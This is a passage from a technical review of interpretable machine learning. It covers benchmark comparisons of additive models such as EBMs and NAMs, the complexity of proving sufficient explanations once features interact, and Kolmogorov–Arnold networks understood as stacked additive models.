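*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among GAMs, this comparison places EBMs and IGANN, a neural GAM, on the frontier between performance and interpretability. This means that no other model in the comparison beats either of them on one measure without doing worse on the other. Mathias Kraus, a coauthor of the comparison, also developed IGANN.

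Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets, all real-world. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, dominated the regression tasks, and dataset characteristics predicted fairly well which method would do best. They found no stable ranking for classification. This fits the argument about noisy yes-or-no outcomes, though other differences between the datasets could also explain it. Since the study includes no black-box models, it can help an analyst choose among interpretable methods but doesn't show how much accuracy these methods give up relative to a black box.

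*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. EBMs have the best average rank, 2.75, ahead of two boosted-tree packages, LightGBM at 2.80 and XGBoost at 3.20. On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM has a slightly higher average AUC than the EBM, 0.9094 against 0.9080. The EBM's overall lead comes from the 16 synthetic datasets, where it scores 0.9350 and the boosted trees about 0.930. Results on synthetic data depend heavily on which functions the researchers choose to generate, so the near-tie on real data is more informative. The paper mainly presents a different, more compact model, so the researchers had little reason to favour EBMs.

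Benchmark results for "EBMs" are hard to compare without knowing whether the models include pair terms. An EBM is a GAM unless it has pair terms, which make it a GA2M, and a GA2M's accuracy is weak evidence of what curves alone can achieve. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) switched off the EBM's interactions on 55 regression datasets to save computing time, and acknowledges that this may understate how well EBMs can do.

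### Tabular foundation models

Boosted trees are no longer always the strongest competitor. Jia and colleagues compared six models on small regression datasets. The EBM and the spline model (PyGAM) both used four interactions that TabDistill had extracted from TabPFN. The table gives each model's average rank by absolute error, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset.

| Model | Average rank |
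|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with four interactions | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| Splines with four interactions | 4.65 |
| Single decision tree | 4.78 |

The EBM ranks ahead of XGBoost, as it did on the smallest datasets in Zschech and colleagues' test, but behind TabPFN. Part of the EBM's result is due to TabPFN, which guided the choice of interactions. The spline model had the same interactions and still ranked below linear regression, so how the terms are fitted can matter more than which terms a model contains.

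Ranks do not show the size of the gap, so TabPFN could be narrowly first on most datasets or far ahead on a few. The result is also limited to small tables, because TabPFN-2, the version tested, supports up to 10,000 records (TabPFN-2.5 supports up to 50,000). Larger tables provide more data for learning interactions, so an additive model might fall further behind on them.

### Results across published studies

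Benchmarks tend to reuse the same public datasets, but *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) takes a wider view. It reviews 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on real data, covering 430 datasets. The papers reported that neural networks were better on 27% of the datasets, GAMs were better on 19% and the two were equivalent on 9%. The result was unclear for the remaining 46%, often because the paper focused on some other model.

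Doohan and colleagues therefore analysed the reported errors themselves. For RMSE, they calculated

log(RMSE of GAM / RMSE of neural network)

which is positive when the neural network is better and zero when the two tie. They used similar ratios for the other common measures, and related them to the size of the dataset, the number of features, the size of the network and the year. The ratios centred on zero, with wide variation. Neural networks tended to do better with more records and more features, although this advantage shrank over time.

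The evidence for an effect of dataset size comes mainly from studies that report AUC. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its estimated size in those studies is hard to believe. For 2011, the middle year, the ratio of the GAM's shortfall from a perfect AUC to the network's is about 16 times as large with at least 2,800 records as with at most 350. The RMSE analysis finds an effect in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant.

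Most of the networks were also very small. Among the datasets for which papers gave enough detail, the median network had 21 parameters, whereas a standard NAM has thousands for each feature. The median dataset had 1,400 records and seven features. The near-tie is therefore good evidence about the small datasets and networks common in applied research, but weak evidence about large modern networks.

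Perhaps the most useful result is that, after accounting for the recorded characteristics, 76% to 97% of the remaining variation (depending on the measure) lay between papers rather than between datasets in the same paper. The datasets in one paper often come from the same field, which explains some of this. But the same team, with its own tuning habits, also works on all of them, and few papers described their tuning in enough detail for Doohan and colleagues to separate the two effects.

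An analyst can measure how much accuracy an additive model gives up on a particular dataset by training three boosted-tree models with equal care. Each tree uses a single feature in the first model, up to two in the second, and as many as it needs in the third. The differences in test error show roughly how much pair terms and higher-order interactions contribute. On bike rentals, this comparison would probably show that single-feature curves alone are not enough.

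## How much harder are explanations to prove once features interact?

Pair terms often make an additive model more accurate, but they make some simple questions about its predictions much harder to answer, such as which of a patient's features were enough to settle the prediction. For a GAM without pair terms, anyone who knows the lowest and highest points of each curve can answer this with a short sum. Once features interact, a computer may have to search an enormous number of combinations.

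### Sufficient explanations

Suppose a model classifies a patient as high-risk if the score is at least zero. A sufficient explanation of this prediction is a set of features whose values for this patient guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. The set of all features is always sufficient, so researchers look for the smallest sufficient set.

In a hypothetical pneumonia model, a patient has a score of 2.0, which is also the margin, or how far the score can fall before the prediction changes. Each feature has a worst-case loss, the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's lowest height. The losses are 1.5 for blood urea, 0.9 for age, 0.4 for blood pressure and 0.2 for temperature.

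In a GAM, the losses from individual features add up. If temperature and blood pressure can take any value, the score falls by at most 0.6. Freeing age as well raises the maximum drop to 1.5, which is still within the margin. Freeing blood urea too would raise it to 3.0, beyond the margin, so blood urea alone is the smallest sufficient explanation. Freeing features in order from smallest loss to largest always finds a smallest explanation, because no other set of the same size has a lower total loss.

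A different order can give a worse result. Starting with blood urea uses up 1.5 of the margin, so age no longer fits. Blood pressure still fits, bringing the total to 1.9, but temperature doesn't, because it would raise the total to 2.1. The explanation consists of the two features that didn't fit, age and temperature. It is subset-minimal, meaning that neither feature can be dropped, but it is twice as large as necessary.

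Without additivity, features don't have separate losses to sort. Thirty features form more than a billion sets, and checking one set can require searching all combinations of the free features' values.

### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists sort such problems into classes. A problem is in P if the number of steps a computer needs to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. It is in NP if every correct "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every correct "no" answer has one. Checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is typically in coNP, because a single counterexample proves that the set is not sufficient.

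Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most five features exists is a problem in Σ₂ᴾ, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It combines a search for a set with a search for counterexamples to that set. Even checking that a given set is sufficient is a coNP problem.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, but most researchers believe they do and that no fast method exists for the hard problems.

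### Which additive models stay easy

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) classifies several questions about GAMs in this way. The table shows part of the results. The class #P contains problems that involve counting solutions, which researchers consider harder still.

| Question | Any GAM, few values per feature | Splines, continuous features | NAMs and EBMs, continuous features |
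|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | P | P | coNP-hard |
| What is the smallest set whose change can flip the prediction? | P | P | NP-hard |
| Is this feature irrelevant to every prediction? | coNP-hard | P | coNP-hard |
| What are the SHAP values of the score? | P | P | #P-hard |
| What are the SHAP values of the predicted class? | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

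The answers to the first three questions depend on the lowest and highest points of the curves. If a feature has only a few possible values, a computer can try them all. If the curve is a cubic spline, each piece reaches its lowest and highest points either at an end or where the slope is zero, which happens in at most two places unless the piece is flat. A spline with ten pieces therefore has at most 31 points to check.

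The curve of a ReLU network consists of straight segments, but their number can double with every layer, so twenty layers of two units each can produce about a million. This is the worst case, and a trained NAM with three hidden layers is unlikely to come close to it.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz also place EBMs among the hard models, which is difficult to reconcile with how EBMs work. An EBM's curve is a step function, both under their definition and in practice, so a computer can find its lowest point by checking each step once. A curve built from a thousand trees with three splits each has at most 3,001 steps. Finding the smallest sufficient set for an EBM without pair terms should therefore be about as easy as for splines.

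One way to make a NAM's explanations easier to prove is to divide each feature's range into a few bins before training, since any GAM with only a few values per feature is easy to search.

Some questions about a GAM are hard to answer even when the whole model is readable. A GAM over thirty yes-or-no features has only sixty curve heights, but it can be hard to find out whether a given feature ever changes the decision. If that feature moves the score by 0.01, it can change the decision only if some combination of the other features brings the score within 0.01 of the threshold. Searching for such a combination resembles the subset sum problem, which is known to be hard. With continuous features and unbroken curves, the other features can produce every total between their lowest and highest, so computing those two totals is enough to answer the question.

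SHAP values are also harder to compute for the predicted class than for the score, for a similar reason. For a GAM's score, they equal the centred shape functions, so computing them only requires averaging each curve. For the predicted class, the calculation must account for how many combinations of feature values fall on each side of the threshold. Rounding can help if the features have few values. If all shape-function heights are multiples of 0.01 and scores lie between −10 and +10, there are only 2,001 possible totals, and a program can add one feature at a time while counting how many combinations lead to each total.

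### Proving explanations for neural additive models

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, present a practical method for NAMs. It uses a neural network verifier, a program that can prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a region. The region is usually a small neighbourhood of the person's own values, so the free features can vary only within it. If the current prediction is positive, the method works as follows:

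1. For each curve, use the verifier to find a lower and an upper limit for the curve's minimum in the region.
2. Check whether the whole curve lies above the midpoint of these limits. If it does, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit, and otherwise it becomes the upper one.
3. Repeat this for all curves in parallel until the limits are narrow enough to rank the features by worst-case loss.
4. Search for the largest number of features that can be free, starting with the smallest losses. Each check with the verifier on the whole model halves the remaining possibilities.

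With 24 features, the last step takes about five checks. Ranking the features takes longer if two losses are nearly equal, because the halving then has to continue. But each round settles one more binary digit, so even in the worst case the number of verifier calls grows only linearly with the length of the model's description. Each call can still be slow, because verification is NP-hard.

Bassan and colleagues compared this method with two greedy searches that start with all features fixed and free them one at a time if the verifier allows it. One search uses a fixed order, and the other starts with the features to which the model is least sensitive. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time.

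| Dataset | New method | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| Home equity loans | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

The new method finds the smallest explanations, so they are never larger than those from the greedy searches. On the credit data, however, a greedy search that orders the features by sensitivity finds explanations that are almost as small. The new method was faster on two datasets but slower than both greedy searches on the home equity data.

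Another experiment replaced the verifier with samples at 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve, much as software draws a plot. This took five to seven seconds and produced smaller explanations, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the home equity data. A narrow dip between two sampled points can make an explanation wrong without being visible in the plot. It would be surprising for this to happen so often with 1,000 points, so some of the failures may instead come from time limits or numerical tolerances in the verifier.

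### How interactions make the problem harder

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study NAMs that also have networks for groups of features. Their main theorem is that finding the smallest sufficient set is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if the groups have a fixed maximum size. The problem is at the same level for neural networks with no additive structure.

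The proof turns terms into logical rules. For example, a model might flag patients who are old and feverish, or young and confused. One term is 1 if a patient is old and feverish and 0 otherwise, another does the same for young and confused, and the constant is −0.5. The score is positive exactly when at least one rule applies. If a patient has both fever and confusion, those symptoms are a sufficient explanation, because one of the rules applies whether the patient is old or young. A reader can't see this from either rule alone, and a model with hundreds of overlapping rules can contain many such combinations.

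However, the printed proof has a gap. It starts from a logic problem in which each rule has at most a fixed number of conditions, but one of the rules mentions every variable. The problem therefore has at most a fixed number of variables, and a computer can solve it quickly by trying every combination of values. The theorem may well be true, but its proof needs to start from a different problem.

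A weaker result is certain and already applies to models with pair terms. Suppose each yes-or-no feature records which of two teams a person joins, and a pair term lowers the score by 1 if two people who dislike each other join different teams. Finding the lowest possible score then means separating as many of these pairs as possible, which is the NP-hard maximum cut problem. Checking whether a single set of features is sufficient is therefore coNP-hard for a model with pair terms. For a GAM over the same features, finding the lowest score only requires picking the lower of two values on each curve.

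### A stricter definition of sufficiency

Refaeli and colleagues describe two ways to make the problem more manageable, one of which is to require strong sufficiency. This lets the same free feature take different values in different terms.

Their example has three yes-or-no features, a constant of zero and two pair terms. The person has the values x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, and the candidate explanation fixes x1 and x3. Only x2 can change:

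| | Term over x1 and x2 | Term over x2 and x3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| x2 = 0 in one term, 1 in the other | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The score is 1 for both possible values of x2, so fixing x1 and x3 is sufficient. Fixing them is not strongly sufficient, because the score is negative in the last row, which combines the worst case of each term. Those worst cases use different values of x2, which no person can have at once, so strong sufficiency is stricter than necessary. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, but the smallest strongly sufficient set may contain more features than the smallest sufficient one.

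The advantage is that worst-case losses add up again, now over terms instead of features. If T stands for a term, U for the free features in it and Δ for the resulting loss, a set is strongly sufficient exactly when

Σ Δ(T, U) ≤ margin

A pair term has three possible losses, for freeing one feature, the other or both. Freeing one feature can affect several terms, so sorting is no longer enough to find the best set. The method instead uses an integer-programming solver, which searches for the best combination of yes-or-no choices. It runs the solver once with upper limits on the losses and once with lower limits. If both runs give explanations of the same size, the one based on the upper limits is a smallest strongly sufficient set. Otherwise, the verifier narrows the limits and the solver runs again.

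Refaeli and colleagues call this tractable because the number of rounds grows only linearly with model size. Each round still includes NP-hard problems, so "tractable" here doesn't mean that the whole problem is in P.

### Small groups of interacting features

The other way keeps the ordinary definition but restricts the model. Two features are linked if they appear in the same term, and features linked directly or through other features form a group. No term therefore contains features from two groups. If all the groups are small, the method can treat each one as a single term. Because the groups share no features, the values chosen for different groups can never conflict, and the method finds the smallest sufficient set for the original model.

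A model with few interactions can still have large groups. Nine pair terms that link ten features in a chain put all ten in one group, which has 1,023 possible combinations of free features. A single feature with many partners also creates a large group. In the intensive care model described earlier, blood urea nitrogen appears in many pair terms, so it and all its partners would be in one group.

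### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues trained two versions of models with pair terms on nine tabular datasets. One version contained all possible pairs, and they explained its predictions with strongly sufficient sets. The other had small groups, so they could find the smallest sufficient sets. The table compares the average size of these explanations, as a percentage of all features, with the size of those found by the better of two greedy searches on the same model.

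| Dataset | All pairs, strongly sufficient | All pairs, greedy | Small groups, smallest | Small groups, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 25.7 | 45.2 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| Bike sharing | 33.5 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| California housing | 19.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| COMPAS | 50.6 | 39.9 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Diabetes | 10.2 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| German credit | 64.9 | 73.9 | 31.3 | 54.8 |
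| Heart disease | 29.1 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| Home equity loans | 38.4 | 72.0 | 21.1 | 55.2 |

The strongly sufficient sets are smaller than both greedy results on only four of the nine datasets. Their main advantage is speed, since they were faster to compute on eight. On the income data, computing one took about a minute on average, compared with more than 36 minutes for either greedy search.

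The largest differences in explanation size probably also come from speed. On the German credit data, the greedy search with a fixed order ran out of time for 196 of 200 people, so its large explanations there may be unfinished.

With small groups, the new method gave the smallest explanations on all nine datasets, as the theory guarantees, though they were only slightly smaller on breast cancer and California housing. It was also faster on seven of the datasets. Restricting the groups lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points compared with the models that contained all pairs.

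Interactions still make explanations slower to prove. On the heart disease dataset, each explanation took an average of one second for a NAM without interactions, 183 seconds for the small-group model and 131 seconds for the model with all pairs. All three had the same accuracy, 85.25%. On California housing, interactions raised accuracy from 86.2% to 87.8% with small groups and 88.9% with all pairs.

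To test larger groups, Refaeli and colleagues trained small-group models on the bike sharing data with terms of up to two, three and four features. The models' accuracies were 0.916, 0.918 and 0.930. Going from two to three features gave about six more correct predictions among 3,476 test records, which could easily be chance. Both of those models were less accurate than the model with all pairs, which reached 0.923. Only the model with four-feature terms did better, but its explanations were much harder to finish with the method.

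### What a short explanation leaves out

The hardness results are about the worst case. Assuming the complexity classes differ, they rule out a fast method that works for every model of a certain kind, but a particular model can still be easy to explain. The California data have eight features, so there are only 256 possible sets of features, and a computer can check them all if each check is fast.

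The guarantee in the nine-dataset experiments is also narrower than "sufficient" implies, because it only covers moves of up to 0.1 standard deviations from the person's own value in each free continuous feature. The smallest explanations for the breast cancer data contained an average of 1.6% of the 30 features, or about half a feature, so they were empty for at least half of the people. An empty explanation means that no change this small to the person's data could flip the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model made that prediction.

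When Refaeli and colleagues let the free features in the heart disease data vary over their whole observed range, the average strongly sufficient set grew from 3.8 to 8.0 of the 13 features. The larger sets provide a stronger guarantee, but they may be larger partly because the free features vary independently, so the prediction must also hold for combinations of values that no real person has.

A prediction can also have several smallest explanations. If the pneumonia patient's score were 2.5 instead of 2.0, either blood urea or age alone would be sufficient. A doctor who sees only one of these explanations could wrongly conclude that the other feature doesn't matter. The explanation also doesn't show whether higher blood urea raises or lowers the risk, which the shape function shows directly.

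These experiments measure the size of explanations and the time needed to find them, not whether people understand the model better. A proof of sufficiency also concerns only the model, so it would not reveal a problem like the misleading asthma curve.

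## In what sense is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network a stack of additive models?

A GA2M represents an interaction between two features with a separate function of both, and models with larger terms do the same for three or more features. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) consists only of one-dimensional curves and sums. Its features interact because the sums from one layer of curves are the inputs to the next.

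The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem inspired the design. It shows that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain can be built from a finite number of continuous one-variable functions and additions. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to networks of any width and depth.

### Edge functions and nodes

In a standard neural network, each connection multiplies its input by a learned number, and each node applies a fixed activation function to the total. In a KAN, each connection carries a learned curve, called an edge function, and the nodes only add. If a layer receives the values x1 to xn, the value of node j in the next layer is

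zj = φj1(x1) + φj2(x2) + ... + φjn(xn)

A layer with n inputs and m outputs therefore has n × m edge functions. Liu and colleagues describe a network by listing the number of nodes in each layer. A [10, 5, 1] network has ten features, five hidden nodes and one output, so it has 50 edge functions in the first layer and five in the second.

Each edge function is the sum of a fixed base function and a spline:

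φ(x) = wb × x/(1 + e^(−x)) + ws × [c1B1(x) + c2B2(x) + ...]

The functions B1, B2 and so on are the same kind of small humps as in a penalised spline. Training determines their coefficients c and the two weights w. The base function, SiLU, is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. A cubic spline on five intervals has eight coefficients, so with the two weights, each edge function has ten adjustable numbers, compared with one weight per edge in a standard network.

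The splines start close to zero, so at first every edge function is roughly a multiple of the base function, which makes training easier. Liu and colleagues trained small KANs on the formula exp(sin(πx) + y²). After ten steps, the KANs with the base function had found the right curves and those without it had not. They explain this by saying that stacked cubic splines behave like polynomials of very high degree. Two cubic layers can produce terms of degree 9 and three layers terms of degree 27, which are hard to handle numerically.

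A spline also covers only a limited interval. The range of a feature such as age is known in advance, but the range of a hidden node changes during training, so the algorithm keeps moving the spline's intervals to match it. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Chebyshev polynomials, Gaussian functions and Fourier series among the functions that can replace splines without changing the rest of the network.

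### Without a hidden layer, a KAN is a GAM

A KAN that connects D features directly to one output node computes

f(x) = φ1(x1) + φ2(x2) + ... + φD(xD)

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network with one layer and one output node is a GAM with spline curves. Centring each edge function and collecting the averages in a constant gives the usual shape functions, and completeness and separability hold. For a binary outcome, a logistic function after the output node turns the sum into a probability, as in any GAM.

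Liu and colleagues fit their curves without the roughness penalty used in a penalised spline, so the number of intervals mostly determines how closely a curve can follow the data. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their [784, 10] network has one input per pixel and one output per digit, so it consists of ten additive models that share the same 784 features.

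With three intervals per curve, this network correctly classified 95.7% of the training images and 93.0% of the test images. With ten intervals, it correctly classified 99.1% of the training images but only 91.7% of the test images, as one would expect if the curves were fitting noise.

The same test shows that curves alone do little for images. A network with straight lines in place of the curves, equivalent to logistic regression, scored 92.5%. Adding a hidden layer of 100 nodes raised the KAN's accuracy to 98.2% and the standard network's to 97.9%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from letting pixels interact, which did not require learned curves. The KAN with the hidden layer took 436 seconds to train, compared with 8 for the standard network.

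### One hidden layer and the learned link

With H hidden nodes between the features and the output, a KAN computes

f(x) = g1(φ11(x1) + ... + φ1D(xD)) + ... + gH(φH1(x1) + ... + φHD(xD))

Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, call each of these H terms a Kolmogorov–Arnold unit and describe it as a GAM with an unknown link. Inside the brackets is an ordinary additive score. The outer curve g turns that score into an output, which is what the inverse of the link function does in a GAM. (By convention, g stands for the link itself in a GAM and for the outer curve in a unit.)

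Division of positive numbers is a simple example. Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] network on x/y, and pruning reduced it to a single unit that uses the identity

x/y = exp(log x − log y)

For x = 8 and y = 2, the inner curves give 2.08 and −0.69, which sum to 1.39, and the outer curve turns this sum into 4. Raising x from 8 to 10 adds 0.22 to the inner sum for any y, but it adds 1 to the output if y is 2 and only 0.5 if y is 4. The inner sum is therefore separable but the output is not, just as log-odds are separable but probabilities are not.

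An analyst who chose a logarithmic link in advance could fit the same function with a standard GAM. With the unit, the analyst doesn't have to know the link. But the learned outer curve may not be monotonic, as a link function must be. If the outer curve is a parabola, a higher inner sum can raise or lower the output, so a rising inner curve no longer shows the direction of an effect.

The formula for adding velocities in special relativity also fits into one unit. If u and v are fractions of the speed of light, the combined velocity is

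(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(arctanh u + arctanh v)

Two velocities of 0.5 each become 0.549 on the transformed scale. Their sum is 1.099, which transforms back to 0.8. Liu and colleagues built a five-layer network for this formula by hand, but pruning a trained KAN gave them one with only two layers. They explain its small size with this identity. However, the identity needs only one hidden node, and their results list two for the pruned network, so it may have computed the formula in a different way.

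A single unit can contain interactions among all its features with only one curve per feature and one outer curve. A unit over five features has six curves, whereas a GA2M needs up to ten heatmaps for the pairs alone and still can't represent three-way interactions. But all the interactions in a unit have to come from the same sum.

Even a product can be too much for one unit. If x and y can be negative, zero or positive, the product is zero whenever x is zero, whatever y is. The outer curve would then have to be zero over the whole range of sums that y can produce. A tiny change in x hardly moves that range, so the output would stay zero for most values of y, although the product no longer is. The KAN that Liu and colleagues trained on this task uses two units:

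2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²)

The first unit squares a sum of two linear functions. The second unit's outer function is linear, so the unit is a GAM. A network with one hidden layer can therefore contain both additive and interacting terms.

### Adding more layers

A KAN is a stack of additive models in the sense that each node after the input layer is the score of an additive model whose features are the nodes of the previous layer. Only the first hidden layer is additive in the original features. The hidden nodes have no target values in the data, so training fits all the layers together to predict the final output.

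Liu and colleagues show the benefit of depth with the function

exp(½[sin(π(x1² + x2²)) + sin(π(x3² + x4²))])

A [4, 2, 1, 1] network can compute the formula from the inside out. The first layer squares the features and adds the squares in two pairs, the second applies a sine to each sum and adds the results, and the third applies the exponential. The trained network had smooth curves. A [4, 9, 1] network has 45 curves instead of 11, but only one hidden layer. It learned strongly oscillating curves, had larger errors and began to overfit as the splines became finer.

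The table compares the architectures for ten features:

| Model | Where the depth is | Do features mix? | Plots for ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | No depth | No | 10 curves |
| NAM | Within each feature | No | 10 curves |
| GA2M | No depth needed | Only in selected pairs | 10 curves and up to 45 heatmaps |
| KAN with one hidden layer of five nodes | Across features | Yes, in every hidden node | 55 curves |
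| KAN with two hidden layers of five nodes | Across features | Yes, in every hidden node | 80 curves |

A NAM and a KAN can both have many layers. In a NAM, everything that happens to age before the final sum depends on age alone, so a reader can plot one curve from age to its contribution, however deep the network is. A KAN combines age with the other features at the first hidden node, so the effect of its later layers cannot be captured in a curve for age alone.

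### Statistical ancestors

Statisticians had worked with nearly all the parts of a KAN long before 2024. Cheon and colleagues trace the history back to projection pursuit regression, which Friedman and Stuetzle introduced in 1981. It predicts with a sum of learned curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the features:

g1(w11x1 + ... + w1DxD) + g2(w21x1 + ... + w2DxD) + ...

A projection pursuit model is a KAN with one hidden layer whose inner curves are all straight lines. It adds its units one at a time, whereas a KAN trains them together.

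Breiman and Friedman's alternating conditional expectations (ACE) algorithm (1985) fits a single sum of curves, one curve per feature, to a learned transformation of the outcome. It alternates between updating the transformation and updating the curves to bring the sum as close as possible to the transformed outcome. Like a Kolmogorov–Arnold unit, ACE has a learned link, but it transforms the outcome rather than the prediction.

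Later methods for GAMs with an unknown link show how close such a model is to an ordinary GAM. Cheon and colleagues use the same approach. To update the inner curves, they replace each person's outcome y with

z + (y − g(z))/g′(z)

where z is the current inner sum and g′ is the slope of the outer curve, and then fit an additive model to these values. If g is the logistic function, its slope is p(1 − p), and this is exactly the adjusted value in Hastie and Tibshirani's local scoring. The only additional step is to re-estimate g itself, by fitting a curve that predicts the outcome from z.

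Horowitz and Mammen (2007), in *Rate-optimal estimation for a general class of nonparametric regression models*, studied how quickly such estimates improve with more data. Cheon and colleagues credit them with a theory that covers sums of units and units nested inside others, so it applies to structures much like a KAN. The errors in their proof shrink in proportion to

n^(−k/(2k+1))

where n is the number of records and k measures the smoothness of the curves. This is the usual rate for estimating a single curve. For k = 2, ten times as many records make the error about 2.5 times smaller, however many features there are. For an unrestricted function of ten features with the same smoothness, they would make it only about 1.4 times smaller. The faster rate is available only if the true function really has this form.

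Other researchers fitted networks of several units with curved inner functions. According to Cheon and colleagues, Coppejans (2004), in *On Kolmogorov's representation of functions of several variables*, used backfitting to fit spline networks of this kind. Kolodyazhniy (2009) used cubic B-splines, the same basis as the original KAN, and fitted the outer layer by least squares and the inner layer by gradient descent. Both models are close to a KAN with one hidden layer.

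Transform regression, described in *Transform Regression and the Kolmogorov Superposition Theorem* (Pednault, 2006), is the ancestor of KANs that most literally stacks additive models. It builds a sequence of additive models by boosting, and each model uses the outputs of earlier stages as additional features. Like a deep KAN, it can apply curves to sums of curves, but it fits one stage after another, while a KAN trains all its layers at once.

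Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others had built networks on the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, and say their contribution is allowing arbitrary width and depth. They cite Horowitz and Mammen but not projection pursuit, ACE, Coppejans or transform regression. Earlier work had already introduced the single unit and the sum of units, but training deep stacks of them by gradient descent and then simplifying them into formulas was largely new.

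### An additive model with a fixed embedding

Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Kolmogorov GAM Networks are all you need!*, propose a model that also combines sums and curves but learns only one curve. For D features, it first computes 2D + 1 new quantities, each a weighted sum of the form

zq = λ1ψ(x1 + qa) + λ2ψ(x2 + qa) + ... + λDψ(xD + qa)

The function ψ, the weights λ and the shift a are fixed in advance and don't depend on the data. The prediction is g(z0) + g(z1) + ... + g(z2D), where g is a small neural network that all the terms share.

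Polson and Sokolov call this a GAM, and it is one in the quantities zq, but it is not additive in the original features because every zq mixes all of them. The function ψ is also fractal-like, with more detail at finer scales. A plot of g would describe the learned part of the model completely, but it would not show how age affects the prediction.

The proposal is mainly about efficiency, since a model with a single learned curve has few parameters. Polson and Sokolov present it as an alternative to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Their worked example uses the Iris dataset, which has only four measurements for each of 150 flowers, so it provides almost no evidence for that claim.

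### The original interpretability claim

Liu and colleagues describe their model and training method as "by design interpretable". In practice, a user has to simplify the trained network before reading it:

1. Start with a network that is larger than necessary. During training, penalise the average absolute height of the curves, and add an entropy penalty, which is lowest when a few curves account for most of the total height.
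2. Plot the network with small curves drawn faintly, so that the important ones stand out.
3. Remove every hidden node whose incoming or outgoing curves are all close to zero.
4. Replace the remaining curves with formulas such as a sine or a logarithm. The user can guess them from the plots or ask the software for suggestions, and the software stretches and shifts each formula to fit its curve.
5. Retrain the remaining numbers and print the complete formula.

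Liu and colleagues began with a [2, 5, 1] network to fit exp(sin(πx) + y²). The penalties made four of the five hidden nodes unnecessary, which reduced the network from 15 curves to three. These looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential, and the final formula matched the true one, with 3.14 in place of π.

The number of hidden nodes that stay active depends on the penalty and the random start. For the same formula, all five stayed active without a penalty. A weak penalty left two nodes that were almost identical except for their sign, and only a stronger one left a single node. Some random starts produced a larger network than necessary. This was an easy case, since the data contained no noise and a single node can represent the formula exactly.

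In a harder example, from knot theory, Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to predict a knot's signature from 17 other invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however the knot is deformed. The KAN reached 81.6% accuracy with about 200 parameters, compared with 78% for an earlier standard network from DeepMind with about 300,000. Most of the KAN's curves were faint, which showed that three invariants mattered far more than the others, and a network with only those three still reached 78.2%.

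This KAN has the shape [17, 1, 14]. Its single hidden node sums 17 shape functions into one score, and a separate curve is applied to that score for each of the 14 possible signatures. The result is therefore good evidence that a learned link can make an additive score more useful, but weak evidence that people can read deep KANs.

One of the physics examples is even closer to a GAM. The task was to predict whether a quantum state is spread out or confined to a small region from its energy and the strength of a potential. Liu and colleagues describe a hypothetical student who fixes the last curve as a logistic function and the curve for the potential as a straight line. The result is a logistic GAM with two features, where only the curve for energy is left to learn.

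Another physics example uses two hidden layers, and the user's knowledge matters more there. The network had an accuracy of 97.7% after pruning. Alice then had to choose a formula for the curves over one of the features. A hyperbolic cosine, which appears in the known solution, gave 96.9%, and a parabola gave 95.4%. A user who didn't expect a hyperbolic cosine could easily have accepted the parabola, since it is simpler and almost as accurate.

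Liu and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They trained 200 networks to search for relations among all the knot invariants, and write that "we have not discovered anything new yet". KANs came second to last on a benchmark for methods that recover formulas from data. Liu and colleagues argue that such benchmarks do not measure the main advantage of KANs, that a user can inspect a network and correct it during the process.

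Liu and colleagues describe KANs as "somewhat related to" GAMs, citing Agarwal and colleagues' paper on NAMs. They call the connection intriguing but leave it outside the paper's scope. This brief treatment is surprising, because several of their most readable networks contain just one additive sum.

### How a recent survey groups the models

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng et al., 2026) sorts models that are interpretable by construction into five groups by design principle. It puts KANs and additive models in the same group, functional transparency, which covers models whose computations are explicit and have a clear mathematical meaning.

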